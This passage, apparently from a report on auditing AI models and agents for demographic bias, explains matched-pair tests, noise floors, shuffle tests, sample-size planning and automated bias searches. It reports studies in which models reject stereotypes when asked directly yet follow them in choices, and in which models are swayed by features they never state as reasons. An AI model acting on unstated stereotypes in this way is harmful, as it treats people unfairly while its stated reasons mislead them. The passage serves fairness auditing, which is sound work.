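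The direction of the flips is better evidence. Random changes should go against women and men about equally often, but DeepSeek's went against women more than twice as often as against men. With the cues removed, its ratio fell to 1.00. The female version lost out in about 8.2% of DeepSeek's pairs and the male version in about 3.8% (calculated from the published figures), a net difference of 4.4 percentage points. Nemotron flipped almost four times as often as DeepSeek, but its net difference was only about 1.8 points, against men. Ranking the models by flip rate would therefore have made DeepSeek look much fairer than Nemotron.

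DeepSeek's bias was also concentrated among patients with chest pain, where 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. A check on group totals would still have passed the model, because the shares of women and men it rated 1 or 2 differed by 2.4 percentage points, within the 5-point limit Young and Matthews had set.

### Why do the results point in different directions?

Models favour white people or men in some of these tests and disfavour them in others. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) changed only the stated race in real emergency records. Five models, each working alone, assigned a different urgency in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, and most of these changes gave the black patient more urgent care. Auditors therefore can't assume that a model will consistently copy familiar human prejudices or consistently reverse them.

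One common explanation is that developers train their models not to discriminate and sometimes overcorrect. This would fit the results of DiscrimEval, where an explicit label had more effect than a name, since a model can more easily react to the word "Black" than to a name that only suggests race. The explanation remains a guess, because testing it properly would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

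Evidence is firmer that the direction of bias depends on who is in the sample. In Young and Matthews's data, Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients under 45, slightly against men, and 2.13 for those aged 65 and over, heavily against women. GPT-4.1-Nano's ratio rose from 0.80 to 1.68 between the same age groups. Two teams testing the same model on patients of different ages could therefore correctly report opposite findings.

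The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When Young and Matthews told GPT-4.1-Nano to ignore demographics and use only clinical severity, its ratio moved from 1.11 to 0.80 and its flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%. The same instruction brought Gemini closer to parity and hardly changed DeepSeek. In the contact-centre study, a fairness instruction reduced the flip rate by 1 to 4 percentage points for seven of the eight models tested. Morla and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks's finding that such instructions stop working in hiring tests once the prompt has realistic detail.

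It also isn't always obvious which outcome is better. A more urgent rating gets a patient seen sooner, so Wang and colleagues count it as more care. But a model might give that rating because it associates black patients with worse health, which is a stereotype even when the patient benefits. A deployer will learn more from testing the exact model and prompt it plans to use, on cases like the ones they will handle, than from a published result for "GPT" or "hiring" in general.

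### What does a name tell the model?

Names are the usual demographic cue, but Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that names can suggest social class as well as race. Some names are also more familiar than others, and Morla and colleagues concede that no test based on names can fully separate race from class and familiarity.

Names can signal class as well as race, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. It is a problem for a scientist who wants to know whether a model responds to race itself. It matters less to a lender, because real applicants have names too, and a name that sounds poor is a bad reason to deny a loan. If such names are more common among black applicants, the lender will turn away more black applicants whether the model is responding to race or class.

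A tester can narrow the uncertainty by using many names per group, choosing names that people associate with similar backgrounds, and swapping names within a group. Young and Matthews swapped names within groups, for example replacing Keisha with Aaliyah, both names typical of black women. With DeepSeek, these swaps flipped the decision in 9.9% of pairs but showed no lean in either direction (a ratio of 1.02). When they kept the name and changed only the stated sex and pronouns, the ratio was 1.57. So for that model, the stated sex was enough to produce a bias against women. The experiment doesn't show what a woman's name would do on its own, because no version used one without the label.

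Stating the trait avoids the ambiguity but can make the prompt unrealistic. Hardly any recruiter would describe a candidate as "a 30-year-old white female accountant", as one DiscrimEval prompt does, and a model may answer more cautiously or generously when a prompt includes such a phrase. Triage notes, however, routinely give a patient's age and sex, so the main cue in EquiTriage is one that a hospital system would receive in practice.

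Cues in speech are even more realistic, but harder to control. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used another model to check that each altered transcript kept its meaning, and it rejected 20% of the versions for ethnicity and religion. Human reviewers judged 98% of the remaining versions with linguistic cues to be equivalent. Even so, a model that marks a worker down for saying "gracias" might be reacting to the worker's ethnicity or to the use of Spanish on an English call. More realistic cues tend to change more things besides the group. Since each type of cue has different flaws, a gap that appears with both names and labels is much more convincing than one that appears with only one.

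### When a difference may be justified

A matched pair shows that a trait changed the decision, but not that the trait should have been irrelevant. For example, DiscrimEval includes ages up to 100 and a question about approving an adoption, and it is reasonable to consider age when a 100-year-old wants to adopt a child.

Medicine is the hardest case because sex affects which illnesses a patient is likely to have. Young and Matthews left 22 patients out of the comparison because their complaints, such as pregnancy or prostate trouble, occur in only one sex. Chest pain is less clear-cut because middle-aged men have more heart attacks than women of the same age, so a model that treats a man's chest pain as more urgent may be reflecting a real difference in risk.

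The evidence gives that defence little support, though. Young and Matthews cite research in which women under 50 who were hospitalised with a heart attack died there more than twice as often as men of the same age. The gap had disappeared among patients in their mid-seventies. If a model were tracking this danger, it should take extra care with younger women, and nothing in the research would justify Gemini's lean against women over 65. Still, deaths in hospital are not the same as urgency on arrival, and the nurses' original ratings can't settle the question because they may be biased too. Young and Matthews call their results disagreements, not proven harm.

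Ideally, clinicians decide before the test for which complaints a patient's sex may legitimately affect the decision, and roughly how much. Any difference outside those limits then counts against the model. In lending or hiring, the equivalent list would be very short.

### Getting more from fewer queries

The number of matched sets grows quickly, and Young and Matthews needed 374,275 model calls for one hospital task and one main trait. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of calls with active auditing, in which the auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next query.

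They measure something other than flips. Take a system that scores online comments for abuse. Its AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen abusive comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. The auditor wants to know how much this differs between comments about two groups:

gap = AUC for group 0 − AUC for group 1

The auditor first sends the system a small, balanced set of comments. She then trains two small models to reproduce the system's scores within a set tolerance, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. If the gap is 0.20 in the first model and 0.06 in the second, the system's gap could still be anywhere in that range. She next sends the system the comments on which the two models disagree most, because those scores will rule out the most possibilities. She repeats the process until the range is narrow enough and takes the midpoint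 as her estimate.

Hartmann and colleagues needed 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap in a comment classifier, while ordinary sampling, balanced across groups, needed 5,956, or 41 times as many. But they had deliberately built a severe bias into that classifier. When they tested GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, on guessing people's occupations from biographies, their method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many. The difference shrank further when they accepted an error of 0.05, to 148 queries against 212.

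The method also requires texts for which the auditor already knows the right answer, whereas a matched set does not. But an auditor could borrow the idea to decide which profiles to test, for instance by concentrating on borderline loan applications. She would find more flips per query, but the flip rate among those profiles would overstate the rate among ordinary applicants, so she would have to correct for how she chose them.

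## Separating bias from random variation in an agent's output

Some of the flips in a matched-pair test would have happened without any change of name. In the contact-centre study, 6.0% of answers changed with the worker's name and 3.8% changed with no edit. The 2.2-point difference is not a reliable measure of bias, because a real bias can add almost nothing to the flip rate. When a test covers more than two groups, the obvious comparison with random variation also makes an unbiased agent look biased.

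Morla and colleagues made that last mistake in an early version of AgentFairBench. Much of the current version is about how to avoid it.

### Measuring the noise floor

Language models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero a model should always pick the most likely word. Even then, its output can vary, because a computer that handles many requests at once rounds its sums slightly differently from one batch to the next. These differences can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

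An agent's noise floor is how much its output varies when the tester submits the same input again. Morla and colleagues ran a Llama model locally at temperature zero, and it repeated its score on 97.3% of identical calls. They used three of Anthropic's Claude models through software that did not let them set the temperature, and those models repeated their scores on 55.6%, 45.1% and 34.8% of identical calls.

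The floor of random variation also depends on the decision. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, tested a clinical agent that makes five model calls per patient, from triage to prescribing and paperwork. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Two runs on the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time overall. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

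So an auditor can't use a noise floor measured on someone else's system, or even on the same model in a different setup. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the clinical agent's noise floor, but that figure is of little use to a hospital whose agent decides only once. Young and Matthews repeated their Gemini cases through a different hosting service from the one they used for their main Gemini results, and they acknowledge that their noise figure is therefore an approximation.

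Repeating a test won't reveal every source of instability. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), rerunning a BBQ audit with new random seeds changed only 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions, but swapping the order of the answer options flipped 38% to 73% of answers in the least stable models. If a tester always lists the white candidate first, repeating the test won't show whether the model favors white candidates or the first option.

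### What AgentFairBench asks a model to do

AgentFairBench contains 48 invented cases: 24 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. Each case is 40 to 75 words long and has no name, pronoun, age or location. The tester adds a name that suggests one of six groups (white, black or Hispanic men or women). The model then returns a yes-or-no decision and a score, from 0 to 100 for job applicants and from 1 to 5 for loan applicants and patients.

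Each case goes to the model under up to five conditions, whose prompts differ only by a sentence or two. Four of them instruct the model to decide directly, to reason step by step first, to imagine an advocate and a sceptic debating the case, or to state whether it would request one more piece of information. The fifth is a control, with an instruction as long as the step-by-step one that doesn't ask for reasoning.

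Every condition in AgentFairBench is a single model call. One model writes both sides of the debate, so the debate does not test real deliberation among agents, and the benchmark never executes a tool. AgentFairBench therefore measures single decisions under prompts that imitate parts of an agent. The control condition is also less neutral than it should be, because its prompt includes an instruction to apply the criteria "uniformly", which sounds like an instruction to be fair.

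One practitioner in each field reviewed the cases without knowing the study was about fairness. For 40 of the 48 cases, they agreed with Morla and colleagues on whether the right answer was a clear yes, a clear no or debatable. The triage reviewer objected that triage sets priorities and doesn't turn patients away, so a "no" means less there than in hiring or lending.

The current version draws on 7,909 decisions, including repeats, by the three Claude models and the Llama model.

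### Why six groups differ more than two runs

If an unbiased model scores the same CV under six names, the scores will differ by chance. The gap between the highest and lowest will usually be larger than the gap between two runs, because the tester has picked the two extremes.

The range of scores from three runs is, on average, 1.5 times the gap between the scores from two runs, whatever the noise looks like. For example, if the three scores are 70, 73 and 78, the gaps between pairs are 3, 5 and 8. The largest gap, which is the range, always equals the sum of the other two, so the average gap is two-thirds of the range.

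If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, two runs differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. The range of six scores averages about 2.53σ, which is 2.25 times as much. With six scores, this factor depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

A similar thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If the model says yes to a case with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

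while *k* runs fail to agree unanimously with probability

1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a model that outputs "yes" 90% of the time, the first expression gives 18% and the second, with six groups, gives 47%. Even if the model were unbiased, a tester who counts a flip whenever any of the six decisions differ would find 2.6 times as many flips as in a comparison of two runs. The table shows this inflation factor for different numbers of groups.

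| Groups | Scores with normal noise | Decisions, 50% yes | Decisions, 90% yes | Decisions, 99% yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 2.60 | 2.96 |
| 12 | 2.89 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 5.74 |

In their first pilot, Morla and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each case under six names and compared the range of scores with the difference between two identical runs. The range was about 2.4 times as large on average. They treated this as a sign of bias in early drafts, but noise alone would make the range of six scores about 2.25 times the difference between two. When they instead divided the range by the range expected from six noisy scores, the average ratio was 0.83, and it was below 1 in all nine combinations of domain and condition they checked.

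Auditors can measure random variation by calling the model several times on identical input, then calculate the range that this noise alone would produce across six groups. They divide the observed range of the groups' scores by that figure, and a ratio near 1 means that the scores spread no more than noise would make them. To check that their software could detect bias, Morla and colleagues ran it on a simulated model that took 25 points off every black woman's score, and the software found the gap.

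### A real bias can hide inside the noise

An agent can have a flip rate no higher than its noise floor and still be biased. Bellibatlu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AgentFairBench, show why with a short piece of algebra. Suppose the agent says yes to a case with probability *p* under one name and *q* under another. Two single runs, one under each name, disagree with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = average noise floor + (*q* − *p*)²

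where the average noise floor is the mean of 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*). Because the formula squares the bias, a moderate bias almost disappears. If the agent invites Greg 60% of the time and Jamal 50% of the time on the same CV, the noise floor averages 49% and the flip rate is 50%. Hardly any audit could detect that one-point difference, although a gap of ten points in interview invitations would matter a great deal to Jamal.

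As in the EquiTriage study, the direction of the flips reveals the bias. Only Greg gets an invitation in 30% of pairs and only Jamal in 20%, so 60% of the flips favour Greg.

### Shuffling the names

With six groups, a tester can use a permutation test to check whether the agent consistently favors some groups over others. If the names make no difference, chance alone determines which of a CV's six scores ended up under which name. The tester can therefore shuffle the group labels among each CV's six scores, calculate each group's average across all the CVs, and record how far apart the averages are. She repeats this thousands of times. If the averages are further apart under the real labels than in 99% of the shuffles, the p-value is about 1%, meaning that a gap that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

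The auditor has to shuffle the group labels within each matched set of CVs, because otherwise a group could get a high average just by receiving the scores of the better CVs. She also can't use the range of scores within a set as her measure, because shuffling doesn't change it. For example, scores of 70, 73 and 78 have a range of 8 however they are labeled.

The shuffle test detects consistent differences between groups, while comparing the range with the noise floor detects large score changes, whether or not they consistently favour one group. If white men scored one point lower than everyone else on each of 24 CVs, the range within each set would hardly widen, but random shuffles would almost never reproduce such a consistent pattern. If a model's scores instead changed by 15 points when the name changed, favouring Jamal on one CV and Greg on the next, the range would be far above the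 noise floor, but the shuffle test would find nothing.

### Thirty-four chances of a false alarm

Morla and colleagues report results for 34 cells, each a combination of a model, a domain and a condition. If a tester treats any p-value below 0.05 as a sign of bias, she will get a false alarm in about one of every twenty unbiased cells. If all 34 cells were unbiased, she should expect 1.7 false alarms, and if the tests were also independent, she would have an 83% chance of at least one.

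The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which AgentFairBench uses, makes the threshold stricter. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05 × 1/34, the second with 0.05 × 2/34, and so on. She accepts the last result whose p-value falls below its limit, along with all those before it. For four of 34 results to be accepted, the fourth-smallest p-value has to be below about 0.006. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted findings should be false.

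A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the tester counts every comparison she made. If she makes 34 comparisons and publishes only the four most striking, readers can't apply the correction.

### Small differences in hiring

Four of the 34 cells remained significant after the correction, all of them in hiring, where Morla and colleagues had raised the number of cases from 12 to 24. These cells involved the Llama model and two of the Claude models, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers tested most.

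White men's names scored lowest in all four. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups was between 1.44 and 2.67 points out of 100. For an individual applicant, random variation between identical calls mattered more than this gap, since the variation between groups was only 0.16 to 0.31 times as large. But over thousands of applicants, the random variation averages out while a consistent bias remains.

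Nobody knows why white men scored lowest. One possibility is that their names were harder to read. Ten volunteers found them slightly harder to pronounce, on average, than the other groups' names, and "Geoffrey Schroeder" was the hardest of all. When Morla and colleagues removed everyone called Schroeder, the effect kept its direction in three of the four cells, growing in two of those and shrinking in one. This is weak evidence against the explanation. Two further cells narrowly missed significance. White men also scored lowest in one of them, but black men scored lowest in the other, which had the largest gap between group averages in the study.

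Adding agent-like structure did not steadily increase the differences, though the raw scores in the pilot could suggest that it did. In Haiku's hiring decisions, the range of scores rose from 7.83 points when the model decided directly to 12.17 when it imagined a debate. But the noise also grew, so the range rose only from 0.85 to 0.96 times the noise floor.

Two other cells, both from the Llama model, had ranges above the noise floor but no consistent order among the groups. This model ran at temperature zero and almost always gave the same output for identical input, so its noise floor was very low. Its outputs may have varied simply because the text had changed.

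Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used medical exam questions to test whether changing a patient's gender affects a model's answers more than rewording does. Changing the gender altered DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, while rewording one sentence without changing its meaning altered it 14.1% of the time. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study with rewording as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and about six would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The same method did find gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it can detect real effects.

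An agent that changes its decision whenever the wording changes shouldn't be choosing whom to interview. Its fault is that it treats everyone arbitrarily, which is different from bias against a group and needs a different fix.

### Did the result replicate?

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reused 36 of AgentFairBench's cases with new names and five other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

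This doesn't really contradict the earlier result. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points out of 100. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.002 to 0.092, so the difference fell just short of statistical significance after the correction. Together, the two studies suggest that any bias these models have when scoring short, invented CVs one at a time is slightly against white applicants and hard to distinguish from zero.

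Vohra and Ravikiran also tested how small a bias they could detect by planting gaps of known size in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 at 0.48. They estimated a planted gap of 0.10 at 0.08, but with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so they could not have distinguished it from no gap.

In one of their own checks, they reworded the prompt and black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points relative to white ones. But the two groups had received different applications in that part of the test, and after correcting for this, the effect of the new wording was 0.01 points. Neither a noise floor nor a correction for multiple tests would have caught the error.

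### The four-fifths rule in a sample of 48

In one of AgentFairBench's hiring cells, the model advanced 50.0% of the least successful group and 64.6% of the most successful. The impact ratio is 0.774, which fails the four-fifths rule because it is below 0.8.

Each group's percentage comes from 48 calls, two for each of 24 CVs, with 24 yeses for one group and 31 for the other. One more yes for the less successful group would have raised the ratio from 24/31, or 0.774, to 25/31, or 0.806, and the model would have passed.

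Comparing the best and worst of six groups makes false alarms more likely, because six scores tend to have a wider range than two. Suppose an unbiased model always accepts the eight clearly strong CVs, always rejects the six clearly weak ones, and has a 50% chance of accepting each of the ten borderline ones on each call. With two calls per CV for each group, it would fail the four-fifths rule in about 44% of audits.

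With a large sample, the four-fifths rule can make the opposite error and pass an agent that has a real gap. An agent that invites 50% of men and 42% of women passes with a ratio of 0.84, even if the tester has run it 100,000 times and is sure the gap is real. In AgentFairBench, only one result that failed the four-fifths rule was also significant in the shuffle test, and it disadvantaged white men.

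### How many runs does an audit need?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes how to apply standard statistical methods, such as those for planning sample sizes, to tests of language models.

Suppose first that an agent handles *n* cases without once doing something forbidden, such as rejecting an applicant for being pregnant. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. A clean record over 300 runs is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and ruling out one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. (For very small samples the shortcut is a little pessimistic. After ten clean runs, like OpenAI's ten manual checks of ChatGPT agent, the exact limit is 26%, not 30%.)

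Now suppose that the auditor wants to detect a 5-point gap between two groups when the agent says yes about half the time. She wants an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of independent runs she needs for each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Detecting a gap half as large, 2.5 points, would require four times as many runs. With 48 independent runs per group, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 29 points or more.

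Matched sets help because the two versions of a case usually get the same decision. If only 10% of pairs disagree, about 310 pairs are enough to detect the same 5-point gap. If half of them disagree, the number needed goes back up to about 1,570, so noise in the agent's decisions removes most of the advantage of matching. Morla and colleagues estimate that they would need about 50 matched sets per cell to reliably detect a moderate effect on scores of half a standard deviation. They had 12 or 24.

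An auditor who can see the model's probabilities, as in DiscrimEval, can learn more from each run. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on probabilities were much more sensitive than flip rates. But when an agent has sent an email or booked an interview, the auditor usually has no such probability to examine.

An auditor who finds no bias should also publish the smallest effect the audit could have detected. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the agent was fair or the test was too small to detect its bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports this figure and the noise floor alongside its estimates.

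### When one run is a long task

AgentFairBench is cheap to run because its prompts are only about 212 tokens long (a token is a short word or part of one). The pilot's main run of 864 calls cost $1.79. At that price, 1,570 calls for each of six groups, or 9,420 in all, would cost about $20.

Agents that work through long tasks use far more text. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times and used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. If each run of a hiring agent cost $5, an assumed figure, the same 9,420 runs would cost $47,100.

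Long tasks are also noisier. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, two runs began with the same 93 tokens before one searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder. Only the second run solved the problem. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, three runs of one task by the same model ended very differently, and one scored zero.

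By one estimate, detecting a 2-point difference between two coding agents takes about nine passes through all 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs, for each agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs per agent. The tasks were unrelated to demographics, but the same calculation applies when an auditor compares an agent's treatment of two groups. Matching runs also helps less when they diverge early, since an agent that starts from the same CV in two runs may soon be looking at different information in each.

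Testing combinations of traits requires more runs and more comparisons. AgentFairBench's six groups become 18 if the tester adds three age bands, and 36 if she also varies whether the applicant mentions a disability. At 1,570 runs per group, 36 groups require 56,520 runs, or about $283,000 at $5 a run. If she tests all 630 possible pairs of groups, a single standout result would need a p-value below about 0.00008 to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

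An auditor who pools all 36 groups to compare women with men needs far fewer runs in each group. But pooling can hide a bias that affects only black women, or only older men with a disability. To find out whether the gap between black and white applicants is 5 points larger among women than among men, she needs about 3,140 independent runs in each of the four groups, twice as many per group as for a simple comparison of two groups. For most long-running agents, an auditor will have to choose a few such combinations in advance and leave the rest untested.

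## Searching for biases that nobody listed in advance

A matched-pair test can find only the biases that somebody thought to test for. A lender who checks an agent for race and sex bias won't learn that it favors applicants who write formally. Researchers look for untested biases by giving models hundreds of everyday choices, by having one model suggest biases to test in another, and by asking the public to hunt for them.

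### Neutral answers, stereotyped choices

Much of this research began with the finding that a model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still follow it when making a choice. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai and colleagues (2024) adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words such as "woman" and "career". A model's response time means little, so they gave models a list of words and asked them to put one of two names beside each. A model that usually puts a man's name beside "salary" and a woman's beside "wedding" associates salary with men and weddings with women.

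They also tested decisions, including one in which two invented people enter a drawing competition and the model suggests who should draw which concept. One concept is less pleasant than the other, but no single suggestion looks discriminatory. A decision scores 1 if the person from the marginalised group gets the worse task and 0 if the other person does, so an unbiased model averages 0.5. A model that gave the black contestant the unpleasant concept in 70 competitions out of 100 would average 0.7.

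In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. When asked directly about African Americans, the models described them much more positively.

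Dialect works as a cue only for groups with a distinct dialect. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) used personas so that its method could apply to any group. A model wrote 100 short biographies for each group, such as 100 women. It then played each character in a situation with two options, such as leaving home before a possible flood or staying. There were four situations, each tested for gender, race and political views, for a total of 12 cases.

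For comparison, they also questioned the models directly. They described the flood, said somebody had left home, and asked for that person's most likely gender, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The gaps in the table are demographic parity differences, averaged over the 12 cases.

| Model | Direct questions: cases with a significant gap | Average gap | Role-play: cases with a significant gap | Average gap |
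|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 | 0.808 | 2 | 0.069 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 0.741 | 10 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 0.000 | 9 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.083 | 11 | 0.549 |

In one of GPT-4o's cases, officials advised people not to join a protest. Of the 100 Asian characters, 99 followed the advice, while none of the black or Native American characters did.

A model that always answers "unknown" gets a perfect score on the direct questions, much as it would on BBQ's ambiguous items. GPT-3's small gaps in role-play aren't a sign of fairness either, because most of its characters made the same choice whatever their biography. The table may therefore overstate its apparent trend, in which bias disappeared from models' answers and grew in their actions as the models improved.

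The results also depended largely on the biographies. The prompt for the flood characters asked the model to describe how likely each person was to evacuate. When Li and colleagues left out that request, or the whole biography, GPT-4o's gender and race gaps in the flood case were no longer significant. So the stereotype seems to have entered when GPT-4o described the character, and the later choice followed from the description. This result is weaker than the title suggests, but it is still a worry for agents with memory, because an agent that writes a note guessing at its user's tastes and consults it a week later goes through the same two steps.

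The characters were also caricatures of whichever trait the model had been given. On average, 73% of the characters defined by gender and 74% of those defined by race left home, but only 39% of those defined by politics did. Everyone has a gender, a race and some political outlook, so these averages ought to be similar.

Some of the gaps match real differences between people. Li and colleagues found enough earlier research on people to check six of them, such as women evacuating more often than men, and GPT-4o's gap ran in the same direction as the human one in all six. A planner simulating a flood might want to keep that difference, but an assistant acting for one particular woman shouldn't assume it applies to her.

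### An atlas of everyday decisions

Alexander and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the persona study, applied the method to everyday activities. They took the American Time Use Survey, which sorts daily life into 465 activities, and dropped 114 that were too vague or otherwise unsuitable. They then paired each of 268 remaining activities with race, gender identity and political views, making 804 pairings.

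For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options. In one situation, a person wakes up with a spreading rash and can use an app to book a same-day slot at a clinic across town, or call a smaller clinic nearby that asks patients to phone first. GPT-5.4 also wrote 20 characters for each group and chose an option for each character. Eighteen of the 20 Asian characters booked through the app, while all the Native American and Pacific Islander characters called.

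To save money, the researchers first ran about a third of the characters and dropped the situation if the gap between groups was below 0.12. Otherwise, they ran all 20 characters per group and kept the situation if its p-value was below 0.05. When a situation failed, they gave GPT-5.4 the size of the gap and had it write a new situation, up to three times.

The text could not contain hints about the trait under test. For example, a choice between "exploring international foods" and "browsing local products" would break this rule in a test of race, because it could link race with foreignness. Two researchers read each surviving situation without knowing the trait and tried to guess it. They discussed 40 situations that might reveal the trait and removed 26 of them, along with three that didn't make sense, which left 506 cases.

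The procedure repeated the search until it found a gap, so the results don't show that GPT-5.4 is biased in 506 of 804 everyday situations. The researchers didn't adjust the p-values for the retries. With four attempts at a threshold of 0.05, a pairing with no real gap has up to a 19% chance of producing a false one. If none of the 804 pairings had a real gap, the procedure would produce up to about 150 false cases. Chance could explain a fair number of the weaker cases, but not most of the atlas.

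Some patterns recurred across unrelated situations. Only 5 of 20 very conservative characters answered the census online, while all the characters in the other political groups did. In 20 cases that offered a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, black and Asian characters. This difference is only suggestive, because its p-value was 0.041 and the researchers had coded five kinds of choice. In nearly half of all cases, at least one group's 20 characters all chose the same option.

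Small assumptions like this could add up. Alexander and colleagues imagine an agent that assumes its Native American user prefers informal channels. It calls the clinic instead of booking online, then texts a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. Neither choice does much harm, but the user ends up with fewer records when they need a refund or want to appeal.

The researchers reran 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The groups' preferences fell in a broadly similar order in 92.8% of cases with Gemini and 94.1% with Qwen, though the same two groups were furthest apart in only about 54%. Non-binary characters also preferred privacy in both reruns. In 13 relevant cases, they chose the more private option 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, 74% with Gemini and 77% with Qwen.

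This agreement is weaker evidence of a shared stereotype than it seems, because Gemini and Qwen played characters that GPT-5.4 had written. The prompt for each biography again included a question about the choice the character would later face, such as how the person decides between a shared reminder system and their own routine. A biography that answers this question leaves little for the model playing the character to decide. Testing whether the models share a stereotype would require each model to write its own characters.

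None of these cases shows how an agent treats a user. The atlas assigns the model a persona, while a personal agent has to work out who its user is and then act for them over many steps. An auditor could test this more directly by taking situations from the atlas, putting the trait in a user's profile, asking the agent to choose on the user's behalf, and repeating the task with the trait changed.

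### What 500 people thought deserved attention

An auditor can't investigate 506 cases at once. Alexander and colleagues therefore asked 500 American adults to compare cases two at a time and pick the one that deserved a bias review first. The participants made 8,010 choices among the 306 cases.

When different people saw the same pair, they picked the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Combined, their choices still placed 70 cases clearly above or below the average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the answers. The highest-ranked case was set in a waiting room before a job interview, where 13 of 20 Pacific Islander characters joined the other applicants' conversation and no white or Asian characters did. The lowest-ranked case was about whether to read a child the last page of a picture book.

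People prioritized high-stakes cases and cases in which a whole group behaved identically. The size of the gap mattered only for political views, and the area of life, such as health or work, explained 6.4% of the variation in priority. An auditor who looked only at large gaps in hiring and medicine would have missed many of the cases people worried about.

The participants had blind spots too. When a stranger tried the front door in one case, 16 of 20 female characters set off an outdoor siren, compared with 3 of 20 male ones. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, but another thought it "definitely fits". When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female ones did, a participant rejected the result because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure."

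Such remarks were uncommon. Of 451 written explanations, 13 defended a gap by invoking a stereotype, and nine dismissed a gap because it contradicted one. But participants weren't asked about stereotypes, and others may have reasoned the same way without writing it down. Gender cases got the lowest priority overall. One in which all 20 non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking a printed one ranked 276th of 306. A vote like this can help an auditor decide where to start, but it's a poor guide to what can safely be ignored, because the most widely believed stereotypes may attract the fewest complaints.

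### Using one model to search another

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases in decisions such as loan approvals. Their program sorts a set of applications into ten clusters and shows three from each cluster to OpenAI's o3 model, which lists features that might sway a decision. Another model then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. The two versions form a matched pair, but a model chose the feature that differs.

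A third model discards features whose two versions also differ in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates. The program also drops a feature if the tested model gives it as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant answers, because the aim is to find influences that the model doesn't state.

The program next counts the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose making 2,500 loan applications more formal turns 90 rejections into approvals and 40 approvals into rejections. If formality made no difference, the 130 changes should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tries. The net effect is 50 extra approvals, or 2 percentage points. To account for testing many features, the program divides the usual 0.05 significance threshold by the number of features it tests.

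Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), this produced 52 significant effects for $5,043, or about $97 each. Every effect of sex favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Most were between 2 and 6 percentage points. This fits the small disadvantage for white men in AgentFairBench, although the rewritten applications may still have contained unintended differences.

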